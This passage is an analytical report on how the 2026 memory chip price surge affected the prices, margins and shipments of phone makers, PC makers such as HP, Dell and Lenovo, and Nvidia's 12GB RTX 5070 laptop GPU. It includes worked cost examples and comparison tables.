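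Financing, as well as income, explains some of the difference between regions. IDC notes that buyers in the US and UK can often pay for a phone in interest-free installments over a long period, and it cites carrier financing as a reason for Western Europe's smaller decline. A $70 price increase adds about $3 a month to a two-year plan, while a buyer who has to pay in cash needs the full $70 at once.

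Counterpoint expects some people to keep their old phones longer or buy used ones instead of new ones, according to 권, and warns that smartphone adoption could slow in low-income countries. Computer Weekly's *Rising memory costs reshape smartphone economics* (2026) reported in June that higher prices were already making buyers rely more on trade-ins and refurbished phones. That report draws on data from the trade-in market, and trade-in schemes are most common in richer countries, so it is weak evidence about buyers in poorer ones.

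A used phone can be a good substitute. A four-year-old flagship often has more RAM and a better processor than a new phone at the same price, although its battery has aged and its security updates may soon end. Supply is limited, however, because fewer phones reach the second-hand market when people in rich countries keep theirs for longer. Reballing also reduces the supply, because nobody can resell a phone after a workshop has removed its memory chip.

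## Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi: who could raise prices and keep buyers

The largest phone brands faced the same rise in memory prices as the makers of cheap phones, but some were far better able to cope with it. Counterpoint expects Apple and Samsung each to ship only 1% fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025, and Huawei to ship 12% more, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026). Xiaomi's shipments fell by 29% in the third quarter.

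Much of the difference is due to gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of the products. Xiaomi's phones had a gross margin of 11.1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Korean news site inews24. That means Xiaomi had about 89 yuan of direct costs for every 100 yuan of phone sales. If those costs had risen by an eighth while prices stayed the same, the increase would have eliminated the gross profit on its phones.

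Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 47.9% for July to September 2026, about one point of which came from tariff refunds. Without the refunds, Apple's costs could rise by almost 90% before its gross profit disappeared. This overstates how much the iPhone's costs could rise, because the figure covers the whole company, including services such as iCloud that don't need memory for each sale. Even so, Apple's margin was wide enough that it could choose how much of the increase in memory costs to pass on, while Xiaomi had to pass on most of it.

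### What Apple charged

Apple's iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 and the larger Pro Max at $1,299, both with 256GB of storage (Apple, 2026). Each costs $100 more than its 2025 predecessor, based on the launch prices TipRanks reported. Finder's *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max* lists the Australian prices, including those for versions with more storage.

| Model and storage | Country | 2025 model | 2026 model | Increase |
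|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone Pro, 256GB | US | $1,099 | $1,199 | 9% |
| iPhone Pro Max, 256GB | US | $1,199 | $1,299 | 8% |
| iPhone Pro, 256GB | Australia | A$1,999 | A$2,099 | 5% |
| iPhone Pro, 512GB | Australia | A$2,399 | A$2,499 | 4% |
| iPhone Pro, 1TB | Australia | A$2,799 | A$3,299 | 18% |
| iPhone Pro Max, 256GB | Australia | A$2,199 | A$2,299 | 5% |

In Australia, upgrading a Pro from 512GB to 1TB now adds A$800 to the price, up from A$400. Upgrading from 256GB to 512GB still adds A$400. Apple kept the advertised starting price down and recovered more from buyers who wanted the most storage, so comparing starting prices understates what some customers pay.

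Apple also introduced its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, which costs from $1,999 with 256GB to $3,199 with 2TB, according to Cult of Mac. It has no 2025 predecessor, so its price can't be used to work out how much of the higher memory costs Apple passed on to buyers.

Analysts' price forecasts had been too low, then too high. In February, Jeff Pu of GF Securities expected the 18 Pro models to cost the same as the 17 Pro models, according to Newswav. By summer, many analysts were suggesting increases of more than $100, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Starts at $1,199, Pro Max at $1,299* (2026).

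### Why $100 was easier for Apple's customers to accept

The iPhone 18 Pro costs $49.95 a month in 24 monthly instalments, up $4.16 from $45.79 for the 17 Pro. Apple also began a 24-month leasing plan in the US, run by the payments company Klarna, with prices from $34.99 a month. Customers on that plan pay less each month than buyers of the 17 Pro did, but they are renting the phone.

US carriers offer up to $1,200 in credits to people who trade in an iPhone 14 or later, enough to cover the 18 Pro's $1,199 starting price. Carriers presumably recover the money through their monthly service plans. Counterpoint lists instalment finance among Apple's main protections, along with its premium market position, loyal customers and priority with suppliers.

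Apple's supply was also more secure. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) said cash reserves and long-term agreements let Apple and Samsung secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. Pu wrote that Apple was negotiating relatively favourable deals with Samsung and SK Hynix and trying to save money on the camera and display.

These arrangements seem to have delayed the higher costs more than they prevented them. In November, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, called the price increases "unprecedented", and Apple expects to pay more for memory in the December quarter and more again in 2027, according to reports collected in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). Apple told investors to expect lower margins over the holidays because of memory costs (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The Apple commentator Jason Snell, quoted in Tsai, concluded that the company had raised prices across its range and was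 also accepting lower margins.

It is too early to say that buyers have accepted the new prices. Apple's iPhone revenue rose 17.5% in the September quarter, a record for that time of year. But the 18 Pro went on sale on 18 September, eight days before the quarter ended, and the Duo reached shops only in October, so most of that revenue must have come from phones Apple launched earlier. The December quarter will be a much better test.

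### Testing the estimate for flagships

In March 2026 Counterpoint Research estimated that the build cost of a flagship phone with 16GB of LPDDR5X memory and 512GB of fast flash storage would rise by $100–150 by the second quarter. DRAM would then make up 23% of the build cost and flash 18%. The firm expected makers to raise the retail prices of some flagships by $150–200. It also cited pressure from expensive new processors made on a 2-nanometre process.

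Apple's $100 increase is at the bottom of the cost range and below the range for retail prices. However, the basic iPhone has half as much storage as Counterpoint's example, so its memory cost should have risen by less. Two later estimates are specific to the iPhone. *Memory Costs Forcing Apple to Raise iPhone 18 Prices* (Qureshi, 2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that the memory in a 256GB Pro model would cost nearly 400% more by the third quarter. *iPhone 18 Pro Bill of Materials Jumps 38% as Memory Costs Dominate* (iClarified, 2026) reported that the phone's total build cost rose about 38% over the year, and said that Apple might accept a lower margin to limit the price rise.

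The two figures are reasonably consistent. If memory prices rose by 400% and caused the whole 38% increase, memory made up about 9.5% of the old phone's build cost (38 ÷ 4). IDC put that share at 10–15% for high-end flagships in late 2025. At 10%, the same price rise would have added 40% to the build cost.

How much of this increase Apple passed on depends on what the 17 Pro's parts cost. A $100 price rise would cover a 38% increase in parts costs only if the 17 Pro's parts cost $263 or less, under a quarter of its retail price. That seems too low, since Apple's total costs are about half its revenue. With an illustrative parts cost of $400, the increase would be $152, and the price rise would cover about two-thirds of it. A partial pass-through also fits Apple's warning about margins.

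Counterpoint's cost estimate looks about right, though perhaps a little low for phones launched in the autumn, since memory prices kept rising after the second quarter. Its retail price forecast was too high for the basic iPhone Pro models. It was arguably too low for the 1TB version, whose Australian price rose by A$500, though that phone has twice the storage of Counterpoint's example.

### Samsung's own memory

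Samsung is the largest maker of DRAM and one of the two largest makers of phones, but there is only weak evidence that its phone division gets cheap memory from its chip division.

Counterpoint says that Samsung can secure supply more flexibly because it makes its own components. It also credits the company's full range of phones and its long relationships with carriers and shops. None of these advantages requires Samsung's phone division to get a discount on memory. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) found that Samsung sought sharper, immediate price increases from phone makers in the second quarter, while SK Hynix raised its prices more gradually. Those were quotes to phone brands in general, and Samsung may treat its own phone division differently.

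A discount on memory for Samsung's phone division would not raise the group's total profit. If the chip division could sell the memory for one phone to an outside customer for $100 but sells it to the phone division for $70, the phone division saves $30 and the chip division earns $30 less. But Samsung does make a large profit from memory in the same years that its phones are expensive to make, so it can afford thin phone margins for a while to keep customers. Apple has to pay for the same choice out of its profits from devices and services.

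Samsung also seems to have limited its price increases. Caixin's *Memory Chip Shortage Widens Divide in Smartphone Market* (2026) attributes the company's resilience in the first quarter to this restraint and to its position in expensive phones, and mentions steady sales of the Galaxy S26 Ultra, its top non-folding model.

Samsung's position is weaker in cheaper phones. Counterpoint expects growth in Samsung's premium and folding phones not to make up for the decline in the cheaper Galaxy A series, and forecasts another 3% fall in the company's total shipments in 2027. Samsung therefore shares some of Xiaomi's problem, but has a much larger premium business to help offset it.

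### Huawei's Chinese components

Huawei did far better than IDC had expected. In December 2025 IDC listed it with Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo and Transsion as thin-margin makers that were likely to suffer substantially. In November 2026 Counterpoint described Huawei as the main exception among Chinese brands.

Counterpoint gives three reasons: Huawei's strong position in China, its access to Chinese-made components, and continued progress at HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs its processors. If the whole market shrinks by about 14% while Huawei grows by 12%, its market share will rise by about 30% (1.12 ÷ 0.86), for example from 4% to 5.2%.

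It is unclear how much of this is due to memory, because the Chinese components include screens, cameras and processors as well as DRAM and flash. Much of the memory made in China seems to stay there, which should help a brand that sells mostly in the country. But Chinese suppliers can also charge more when world prices rise. Huawei's Chinese suppliers have given it an advantage over its rivals for a year, but Counterpoint expects its shipments to fall in 2027 because of high prices and limited supply.

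### Xiaomi's smaller, more expensive business

Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said on the company's November 2025 results call that cost pressure would be much heavier in 2026 and that price rises alone would not absorb it, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi warns of higher smartphone prices due to surging memory chip costs*. Some customers had already complained about the price of a new phone, the Redmi K90. Dolphin Research's minutes of the call show that Xiaomi had secured its supply for 2026, but that its costs were rising faster than its prices and it expected lower margins.

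Xiaomi also had a stock of memory bought on good terms. According to *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉！卢伟冰谈内存涨价，透露具身机器人聚焦三大方向* (杨, 2026), Lu called it a cushion against the price increases of the past few quarters. Many of Xiaomi's customers couldn't pay what a phone now cost to make, and since the company had supply, this explains the fall in its shipments better than a lack of memory does.

Xiaomi responded by selling fewer cheap phones and more expensive ones. In September it launched the Xiaomi 18 Pro from 5,999 yuan, the 18 Pro Max from 6,999 yuan and a folding phone from 10,999 yuan, according to ITBear's *小米集团 Xiaomi Corporation 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says phones at 3,000 yuan and above made up 32.1% of its unit sales in mainland China in the second quarter, up 4.5 percentage points from a year earlier.

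| Quarter | Phones shipped | Average selling price | Gross margin | Gross profit per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 42.4m | 1,073 yuan | 11.5% | 123 yuan |
| Q3 2025 | 43.3m | about 1,063 yuan | 11.1% | about 118 yuan |
| Q1 2026 | 33.8m | 1,310 yuan | 10.1% | 132 yuan |
| Q2 2026 | 31.2m | 1,351 yuan | 8.5% | 115 yuan |
| Q3 2026 | 30.7m | 1,486 yuan | 9.2% | about 137 yuan |

The last column is the average price multiplied by the margin. Xiaomi's margin fell by almost two percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but it earned about 19 yuan more on each phone because its average price rose by 40%. It sold fewer phones, so total gross profit from them fell by about 18%, from roughly 5.1 billion to 4.2 billion yuan, even though phone revenue fell by less than 1%.

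The 40% is a rise in Xiaomi's average selling price, which can go up without a change in the price of any model if, for example, a company drops its 700-yuan phones. To explain the second quarter's 26% rise, Xiaomi cited a changed range of products, a larger share of sales in mainland China and the launch of the Xiaomi 17T series abroad. The price increase for the same kind of Xiaomi phone was probably well below 40%, but the company's accounts don't separate price increases from changes in which phones it sold.

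In Xiaomi's second-quarter accounts, revenue per phone rose by 278 yuan from a year earlier and cost per phone rose by about 285 yuan. Xiaomi therefore recovered nearly all of the extra cost, including the cost of better cameras and screens.

Xiaomi's margin recovered slightly in the third quarter, from 8.5% to 9.2%. ITBear's transcript gives the rise as 0.6 points from a year earlier, which can't be right if the margin was 11.1% then. The figure fits the change from the previous quarter. Lu said the third quarter was the hardest he had known in the industry, and that Xiaomi wanted to protect its margin with better products instead of simply charging more for the same ones.

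In May TrendForce warned that phone brands might also struggle to buy all the memory they had agreed to at the end of 2025, because they were making fewer phones. Long-term agreements can commit the buyer as well as the supplier. TrendForce named no companies, but a brand that ships 29% fewer phones is more likely to have promised to buy too much.

### Less memory in each tier, more in the average phone

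TrendForce also reported in May that 12GB of RAM was becoming the usual amount in high-end phones and that fewer had 16GB. Mid-range phones were going back to 8GB, and most entry-level phones had about 4GB. In December, IDC had similarly predicted that Pro models would stay at 12GB instead of moving to 16GB.

Yet TrendForce expected the average phone of 2026 to have 8.5GB of RAM, 10% more than in 2025. Both can be true because the average depends on how many phones the industry makes in each tier. The example below uses invented production figures and keeps the RAM in each tier the same in both years.

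| Tier | RAM per phone | Phones in 2025 | Phones in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 12GB | 28 | 28 |
| Mid-range | 8GB | 37 | 37 |
| Entry-level | 4GB | 35 | 18 |
| Total | | 100 | 83 |
| Average RAM | | 7.7GB | 8.5GB |

In the example, average memory per phone rises by 10% only because about half of the cheap phones are gone, and the industry uses 9% less DRAM. In the real market, makers are also phasing out models with 2GB and 3GB, which raises the average, and moving from 16GB to 12GB in top models, which lowers it. So the real fall in entry-level phones could be smaller than in the example.

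Brands are using software to try to make up for the smaller amounts of RAM in each tier. TrendForce reports that they are working with app developers to reduce memory use and moving more services from the phone to the cloud.

### Who gained market share

Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Decline 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Samsung and Apple gained share, while the declines at Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo got worse. A company could gain share while selling fewer phones, as long as its shipments fell by less than 22%.

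Xiaomi's share was 12%, according to Counterpoint's figures in *Xiaomi's Profit Falls 57% as Memory Costs Squeeze Phones* (Faisal, 2026). The Standard gave it as 13.6% a year earlier. The two figures may come from different firms, but Xiaomi's own shipments divided by IDC's market totals show a similar fall, from about 13.2% to 12.0%. On its November call, Xiaomi said its share had risen for three quarters in a row. It was comparing each quarter with the one before, so its share could still have been lower than in the third quarter of 2025.

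| Company | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −1% | −4% |
| Samsung | −1% | −3% |
| Huawei | +12% | Decline |
| Whole market | −13.9% | −6% |

If Counterpoint's November forecasts, as IT之家 reported them, are right, Apple's and Samsung's market shares will each grow by about 15% in 2026. A company with 20% of the market, for example, would end up with about 23%. Almost all of that gain would come from other brands selling less.

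Honor grew in the first quarter without Huawei's domestic advantages. Its shipments rose 24% as it expanded abroad, while Xiaomi's fell by about 19%, according to Caixin. But Honor's increase came before the steepest rises in phone memory costs had fully reached retail prices.

Third-quarter shipments may also overstate demand. IDC said some brands had raised their production plans because they expected components to be harder to get in 2027, and it warned that stocks could build up if demand stayed weak. Francisco Jeronimo, an IDC vice president, said Chinese brands had to choose between protecting margins and defending volume. Xiaomi's third-quarter results suggest it chose to protect margins.

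## Laptops and desktops: HP, Dell, Lenovo and Apple

Memory costs are better documented for PCs than for phones. Research firms can identify the memory chips in a phone but have to estimate what its maker paid for them, while HP told investors what share of its parts costs went to memory. That share rose from less than a fifth to about two-fifths within a year. HP raised its prices, but it still earned less on each machine and sold far fewer of them.

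### HP's cost disclosure

On HP's February 2026 earnings call, finance chief Karen Parkhill put memory and storage at "roughly 35%" of the cost of building its PCs for the year, up from the "roughly 15% to 18%" given on the previous quarter's call.

The 35% figure covers flash storage as well as DRAM, and it applies only to the PC itself. About a third of the PC division's profit comes from accessories, services and other businesses that don't depend on memory. The figure was also a forecast of the average for HP's fiscal year, which ended in October 2026, and HP expected the largest cost increases in the second half. Some press reports left out these details. Thurrott's *HP Revenues Up 6.9 Percent But Company Warns on RAM Prices*, for example, presented 35% as the share for RAM alone and as a level HP had already reached.

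The share of the build cost that went to memory and storage kept rising. In August, HP said it expected a further increase, though input costs in general would rise more slowly from then on (Alspach, 2026, *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*). In November, Parkhill said memory and storage had been "closer to 40 percent" of the build cost in the final quarter (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). HP will not update the figure again (Ehsan, 2026, *HP Earnings*), so outsiders will have to use the division's profit margin to judge the cost pressure.

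If the other parts of a PC cost the same as before, a rise in memory's share from 15–18% to 40% means that memory and storage cost 3.0 to 3.8 times as much per machine. The whole build cost would have risen by 37–42%. HP was also saving on other parts, as phone makers did, so the true multiple may be a little lower.

HP's memory bill rose by less than the contract price of DDR5, which went up 5.5-fold over roughly the same period. HP had built up stocks for its main products, which would have delayed the effect, and it was introducing versions with less memory.

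HP's long-term agreements probably helped more with supply than with price. They covered the memory it needed for fiscal 2026, but HP fixed the price on a rolling basis. In February it was already seeing memory prices about double those of the previous quarter. A PC maker with agreements like these can be fairly sure of getting its chips, but not of what they will cost in six months.

HP also halved the time it takes to approve a new memory part and added suppliers. When an analyst asked whether the new suppliers were Chinese, Ketan Patel, who runs HP's PC business, didn't name them but said HP was approving parts for different products according to the rules of each country where it could ship them.

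### What HP charged and what it earned

HP's price rises took months to show up in its results. In the quarter to January 2026, its PC revenue rose 11% while the number of PCs it sold rose 12%, so revenue per PC fell slightly even though HP had begun to charge more. Large orders from schools pulled the average down. Patel said new prices take effect at once in some sales channels and after a few months in others, because some sales are under contracts of varying lengths. Some consumers bought in December to avoid the increases.

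In the quarter to October, HP's PC revenue rose 14% from a year earlier, to $11.8 billion, while the number of PCs it shipped fell 29%. Revenue per PC therefore rose by about 60%.

| HP, August–October 2026 | Revenue | PCs shipped | Revenue per PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | −7% | −31% | +35% |
| Commercial | +23% | −28% | +71% |
| All PCs | +14% | −29% | +61% |

Individual HP laptops did not necessarily become 61% more expensive. The division's revenue includes accessories and services, which don't shrink in step with PC shipments, and business customers moved to more expensive machines. AI PCs, which have a processor for running AI programs on the machine itself, rose from 35% of HP's shipments in the quarter to January to nearly 60%. Memory costs can't explain all of the 71% increase in commercial revenue per PC, because the build cost of an unchanged machine rose by around 40%. Most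 of the rest probably came from a change in what businesses bought.

Operating margin, the share of revenue left after parts and running costs, fell from 5.8% to 3.0% over the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). That works out to an operating profit of roughly $600 million in the 2025 quarter and $354 million in the 2026 quarter. Profit per PC shipped fell by about 17%. Xiaomi, by contrast, earned more on each phone, but that was gross profit, which is calculated before the running costs that HP's figure subtracts.

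HP as a whole earned more than it had forecast in February, when it expected adjusted earnings for the year near the bottom of a range of $2.90 to $3.20 a share. They came to $3.33, or $3.07 without 26 cents of tariff refunds. The printer business, which had an operating margin of 19.7% in the final quarter, made up for some of the weakness in PCs.

Some of the price increases may not last, even though parts for new PCs are getting more expensive. Consumer demand weakened late in the quarter, and HP plans more promotions to clear stock, Ehsan reports. HP had $12.3 billion of inventory at the end of October, enough for 84 days of sales, up from 73 a quarter earlier, though this includes printers and unused parts.

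### A worked example of pass-through

If a laptop has $400 of parts and memory and storage make up 17% of that, the middle of HP's original range, they cost $68 and the other parts cost $332. If the price of memory and storage then triples, they cost $204 and the total rises by $136, or 34%, to $536. Their share is then 38%, close to what HP reported for its final quarter.

Suppose that the maker sells this laptop directly to customers for $700 before tax, and that its operating profit was 5.8% of the price, or about $41, the same margin as HP's in late 2025. The table shows what happens if nothing else changes.

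| Pass-through | Retail price | Price rise | Left after parts | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $700 | | $300 | $41 |
| Full | $836 | 19% | $300 | $41 |
| Half | $768 | 10% | $232 | −$27 |
| None | $700 | 0% | $164 | −$95 |

With a margin this thin, a maker loses money on the laptop unless it passes on at least 70% of the increase. To end up with a 3.0% margin, as HP did, it would have to raise the price by about $120, or 88% of the increase.

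Even if a maker passes its whole cost increase on to buyers, it is worse off if it sells fewer laptops, because fewer sales have to pay for the same engineers, offices and advertising. If a retailer keeps a fixed percentage of each sale, a $136 increase at the factory also becomes a larger increase in the shop.

Patel said that HP would pass on higher memory costs but limit the rise in the system's price by using cheaper versions of other parts or leaving some out. In the example, spending a tenth less on the other parts would recover $33, about a quarter of the extra cost.

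### Dell held prices down, then changed them all at once

Dell chose to absorb higher costs temporarily to win customers. Dell (2026) told investors in February that it had raised server prices on 10 December 2025 but held off on PCs because it had been gaining market share since October. Chief operating officer Jeff Clarke said the PC business had grown 18% in a market that grew 10%. These figures probably count machines, since revenue rose 14%. Distributors across the industry also had unusually large stocks, which further delayed price increases.

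Dell's PC operating margin was only 4.7% in the quarter to January. On 6 January it raised its PC prices and changed tens of thousands of open quotes at once. A quote is an offer to sell at a stated price for a set time, and large companies often take weeks to approve one. If memory prices double over a quarter, a PC maker that quotes a price in the first week and buys the chips in the tenth must absorb the increase. Dell therefore reduced its discounts and made its quotes "valid for the shortest period of time they've ever been", as Clarke put it in remarks reported by CIO Dive.

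Clarke also referred to recovering two-thirds of a cost increase within 90 days, which Dell had learned to do during the pandemic. For the laptop in the example, that would leave $45 of the $136 unrecovered after three months, slightly more than the operating profit on the machine. PCs are harder to reprice than servers because Dell sells so many of them in so many separate deals.

The new prices seemed to work very well at first. In the quarter to the start of May, PC revenue rose 17% to $14.6 billion and the operating margin reached 8%, according to Dell (2026). The company credited strong demand from large businesses, which also bought more of its profitable accessories. But Clarke acknowledged that some customers were buying early because they feared shortages and further price rises. Dell expected the margin to fall to about 6% in the next quarter.

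PC revenue growth then slowed to 3% year on year in the quarter to October, and Dell (2026) reported a 6% fall in the division's operating income, to $704 million. Sales to businesses rose 6% while sales to consumers fell 15%, according to 凤凰网's *戴尔第三财季营收549亿美元增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元、订单积压1323亿* (2026). The slowdown is consistent with customers having bought in spring the PCs they needed for autumn, though higher prices would also have deterred some of them.

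HP's and Dell's fiscal quarters end within a day or so of each other, so their results are easy to compare.

| Quarter | HP: PC revenue | HP: PC margin | Dell: PC revenue | Dell: PC margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2025 | about $10.4bn | 5.8% | $12.5bn | 6.0% |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | +11% on the year | 5% | $13.5bn (+14%) | 4.7% |
| Aug–Oct 2026 | $11.8bn (+14%) | 3.0% | $12.9bn (+3%) | 5.5% |

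Dell's margins for the two autumn quarters are its operating income divided by its revenue. Over the year, Dell's margin fell by half a percentage point and HP's fell by almost three, even though HP's revenue grew much faster.

Part of the reason is probably that HP depends more than Dell on consumers, who are now waiting for discounts. Consumers accounted for 12% of Dell's PC revenue in the latest quarter and, based on HP's growth rates, about a quarter of HP's.

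Dell may also get better terms from memory suppliers because it buys so much for its servers, but its accounts don't show this. Its inventories rose from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). Most of the increase could be server parts, since Dell sold $22 billion of AI servers in the same quarter, and a given quantity of memory is also worth more than it was. The increase therefore doesn't show that Dell has stockpiled memory for laptops.

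Servers and storage now produce 91% of the operating income of Dell's two main divisions, up from 70% a year earlier. Dell can therefore accept a weak year in PCs if that wins customers, as Samsung can with its phones. Clarke expects Dell's supply position to help it gain share for the next couple of years, according to CRN's *Dell COO Jeff Clarke*. He also sees no end to frequent repricing. UBS expects pressure on Dell's PC margins to last because it does not expect memory prices to fall, according to Wccftech's *Sharp Memory Price Jumps Will Be Felt More Severely In Dell’s PC*.

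### Lenovo's stockpile

Lenovo, the world's largest PC maker, relied more openly on stockpiled parts. Its finance chief, Winston Cheng, said in November 2025 that the company was holding about 50% more components than usual.

A stockpile like that delays the effect of higher memory prices briefly, but it can't keep a laptop cheap through a year of increases. If a maker normally keeps enough memory for two months, 50% more gives it one extra month at the old price. The extra month helps when prices double within a quarter, because the maker can undercut competitors or earn more on each machine until the old chips run out.

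Lenovo reportedly told business customers that its existing price quotes would expire on 1 January 2026, five days before Dell changed its own.

### Apple's Macs

Apple entered the shortage with much more room to absorb higher memory costs, because it had always charged far more for extra memory than the chips cost. In 2025 it charged $200 to add 8GB to a MacBook Air. At the contract price of ordinary DDR5, 8GB of chips cost about $35 in October 2025 and $192 by September 2026. Macs use LPDDR, which has its own price, and Apple negotiates its own terms, but the comparison shows how the shortage could use up most of the profit on an upgrade.

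The MacBook Air Apple introduced in March 2026 started at $1,099, $100 more than the previous model, with 512GB of storage instead of 256GB. Buyers who wanted 512GB paid less than before, but those who needed only 256GB had to pay more. Apple later did the reverse with the iPhone 18 Pro, raising the price of the largest storage option the most.

Apple also stopped offering the Mac Studio, its compact desktop for professionals, with 512GB of memory, as much as 32 laptops with 16GB each. People bought this version largely to run big AI models locally, so AI was increasing demand for it while also making memory scarce. Dropping it freed memory for machines that sell in far larger numbers.

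At the low end of its range, Apple brought back the 8GB Mac in March with the MacBook Neo, which launched at $599. The Neo has half the memory of the cheapest MacBook Air and a processor designed for the iPhone. Apple had raised the minimum memory for its other Macs to 16GB less than two years before.

### Less memory in the same laptop

At the contract prices above, cutting a laptop's memory from 16GB to 8GB saved a PC maker more than five times as much in September 2026 as in October 2025. Fitting a smaller drive also saves far more than it used to.

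HP said in February that it would introduce low-memory versions of its PCs and leave out other features to fit particular customers' budgets. It uses software that monitors how employees use their computers to suggest how much memory each job needs. A company that has bought 16GB laptops for everyone may well have staff who only use a browser and email, and it can save a lot by giving them less memory, but a household that buys one laptop for everything can't do this.

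HP's $699 OmniBook 5 was the first product of its effort to redesign machines before raising prices, according to Ehsan.

The long-run cost of an 8GB laptop depends on whether its memory can be replaced. Some laptops hold memory on small cards in sockets, so the owner can add more if prices fall. Thin laptops usually have LPDDR memory soldered to the circuit board, so a buyer who chooses less memory in 2026 to save money can't add more later. Sockets also let companies sell laptops without memory, as Framework, a small maker of repairable laptops, does. This lowers the advertised price, but the buyer then has to get memory at retail prices.

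### The 16GB minimum for Copilot+ PCs

Microsoft requires at least 16GB of memory in any computer sold as a Copilot+ PC, its label for Windows machines that can run certain AI features without an internet connection. A laptop with 8GB can run Windows 11, but it can't offer those features.

The technical reason for the requirement is that a language model has to stay in memory while it runs. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 4GB if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. On an 8GB laptop, that leaves about 4GB for Windows, the browser and everything else.

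PC makers have spent two years promoting AI PCs as the reason to buy a new computer. HP needs that reason more now that most of its customers have replaced the machines that couldn't run Windows 11. Its executives say businesses want to run AI locally to save on cloud fees, keep data secure and get faster responses. Yet local AI programs need memory, and the cheapest way to limit a laptop's cost is to include less of it. Ehsan also points out this conflict.

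HP seems to be responding by dividing its range. Business customers, who accounted for all of its revenue growth, are buying premium AI PCs with plenty of memory, while the low-memory versions are for people with a fixed budget. AI PCs rose to nearly 60% of HP's shipments, but the share that meets Microsoft's Copilot+ standard may be smaller, because the industry also uses the term "AI PC" for computers whose AI processors are too slow for Copilot+. Part of the rise also came from cheaper machines dropping out of the total. HP shipped 29% fewer PCs overall, so even if it had shipped as many AI PCs as a year earlier, their share would have risen by about 40%.

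### Laptops under $500

Gartner, a research firm, forecast in early 2026 that laptops under $500 would become unviable within two years. During the 2026 holiday season, shops were still discounting some laptops with 16GB of memory to less than $500.

These discounts are weak evidence against the forecast. At the contract price in September, the DDR5 chips for 16GB cost $384. In a $500 laptop, that would leave $116 for the processor, screen, battery, drive, Windows licence, assembly and the shop's margin. Older DDR4 was no cheaper. Unless the maker paid far less than the benchmark price for memory, nobody could profitably build and sell a 16GB laptop for under $500.

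Some makers probably did pay far less for memory. In the worked example, which roughly reproduces HP's cost shares, memory and storage together cost only $204. A company with old stock or a good contract might have bought 16GB for half the September price, which makes a $500 laptop just possible. But HP's plan to clear inventory through promotions suggests a simpler explanation for many of the deals. Makers and shops had built or bought these machines earlier, demand was weaker than they expected, and it was better to sell them cheaply than to keep them, so the deals will last only until that stock is sold.

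If memory triples in price and the maker passes on the full increase, a laptop with the same cost proportions as the one in the example will stay under $500 only if it sold for less than about $420 before the shortage. Basic models with 8GB or less could therefore stay under $500 for some time, while 16GB models rise above it. Memory probably makes up a larger share of the cost of a very cheap laptop, as it does with phones, which would lower the $420 limit.

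Gartner's two-year forecast runs until early 2028, so one holiday season could not have proved it right or wrong. The regular prices of laptops that makers introduce in 2027 will be a better test than discounts on machines they built in 2026. HP launched its first attempt at a cheaper design at $699.

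## Graphics chips: Nvidia's 12GB RTX 5070 laptop GPU and desktop cards

In late April 2026, while HP and Apple were bringing back computers with 8GB of memory, Nvidia announced a version of the GeForce RTX 5070 laptop GPU with 12GB instead of 8GB. It gave the shortage as the reason. The shortage could lead to more memory per GPU because this GPU needs four memory chips whatever their size, and Nvidia could get some larger chips in addition to its usual ones.

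A GPU, or graphics processing unit, draws the images in games and runs many AI programs. It has its own video memory, separate from the computer's RAM. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design GPUs and sell them to laptop makers and to board partners such as Asus and Colorful, which build desktop graphics cards.

### The announcement in the driver notes

Nvidia announced the 12GB RTX 5070 laptop GPU near the end of a post on its website, *Conan Exiles Enhanced GeForce Game Ready Driver Released* (Burnes, 2026), about driver software for a video game. Burnes wrote that memory was in short supply and that the new version's 24Gb chips would give laptop makers "access to an additional pool of memory" besides the 16Gb chips in most GeForce GPUs. The 8GB version would stay on sale.

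Lenovo and MSI had mentioned the 12GB RTX 5070 laptop GPU since March but quickly deleted the references, according to Notebookcheck's *Official* (2026).

### How four chips make 8GB or 12GB

The RTX 5070 laptop GPU has a 128-bit memory bus, which means 128 data lines connect it to its memory. Each GDDR7 chip uses 32 of those lines, so the bus takes four chips. Four 16-gigabit (2GB) chips provide 8GB of memory, and four 24-gigabit (3GB) chips provide 12GB.

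Bandwidth, the amount of data the GPU can read or write each second, depends on the number of lines and their speed. Each of the 128 lines carries 24 gigabits a second, which gives 128 × 24 / 8 = 384 gigabytes a second regardless of the chips' capacity. TechSpot (2026) reached this figure at launch by assuming that the memory speed had not changed, and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 50 Series Laptops* now lists 384GB/s for both versions.

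Some early coverage wrongly listed the 12GB version with a 192-bit bus. Commenters on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia quietly launches 12GB RTX 5070 laptop GPU* objected that a 192-bit bus needs six memory chips, and six 24Gb chips would hold 18GB. The article's table now shows 128 bits. The mistake is understandable because the next model up, the RTX 5070 Ti, does have a 192-bit bus and 12GB of memory.

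| Laptop GPU | Bus width | Memory chips | Memory | Bandwidth | Processing cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 128-bit | 4 × 16Gb | 8GB | 384GB/s | 3,328 |
| RTX 5070 (8GB) | 128-bit | 4 × 16Gb | 8GB | 384GB/s | 4,608 |
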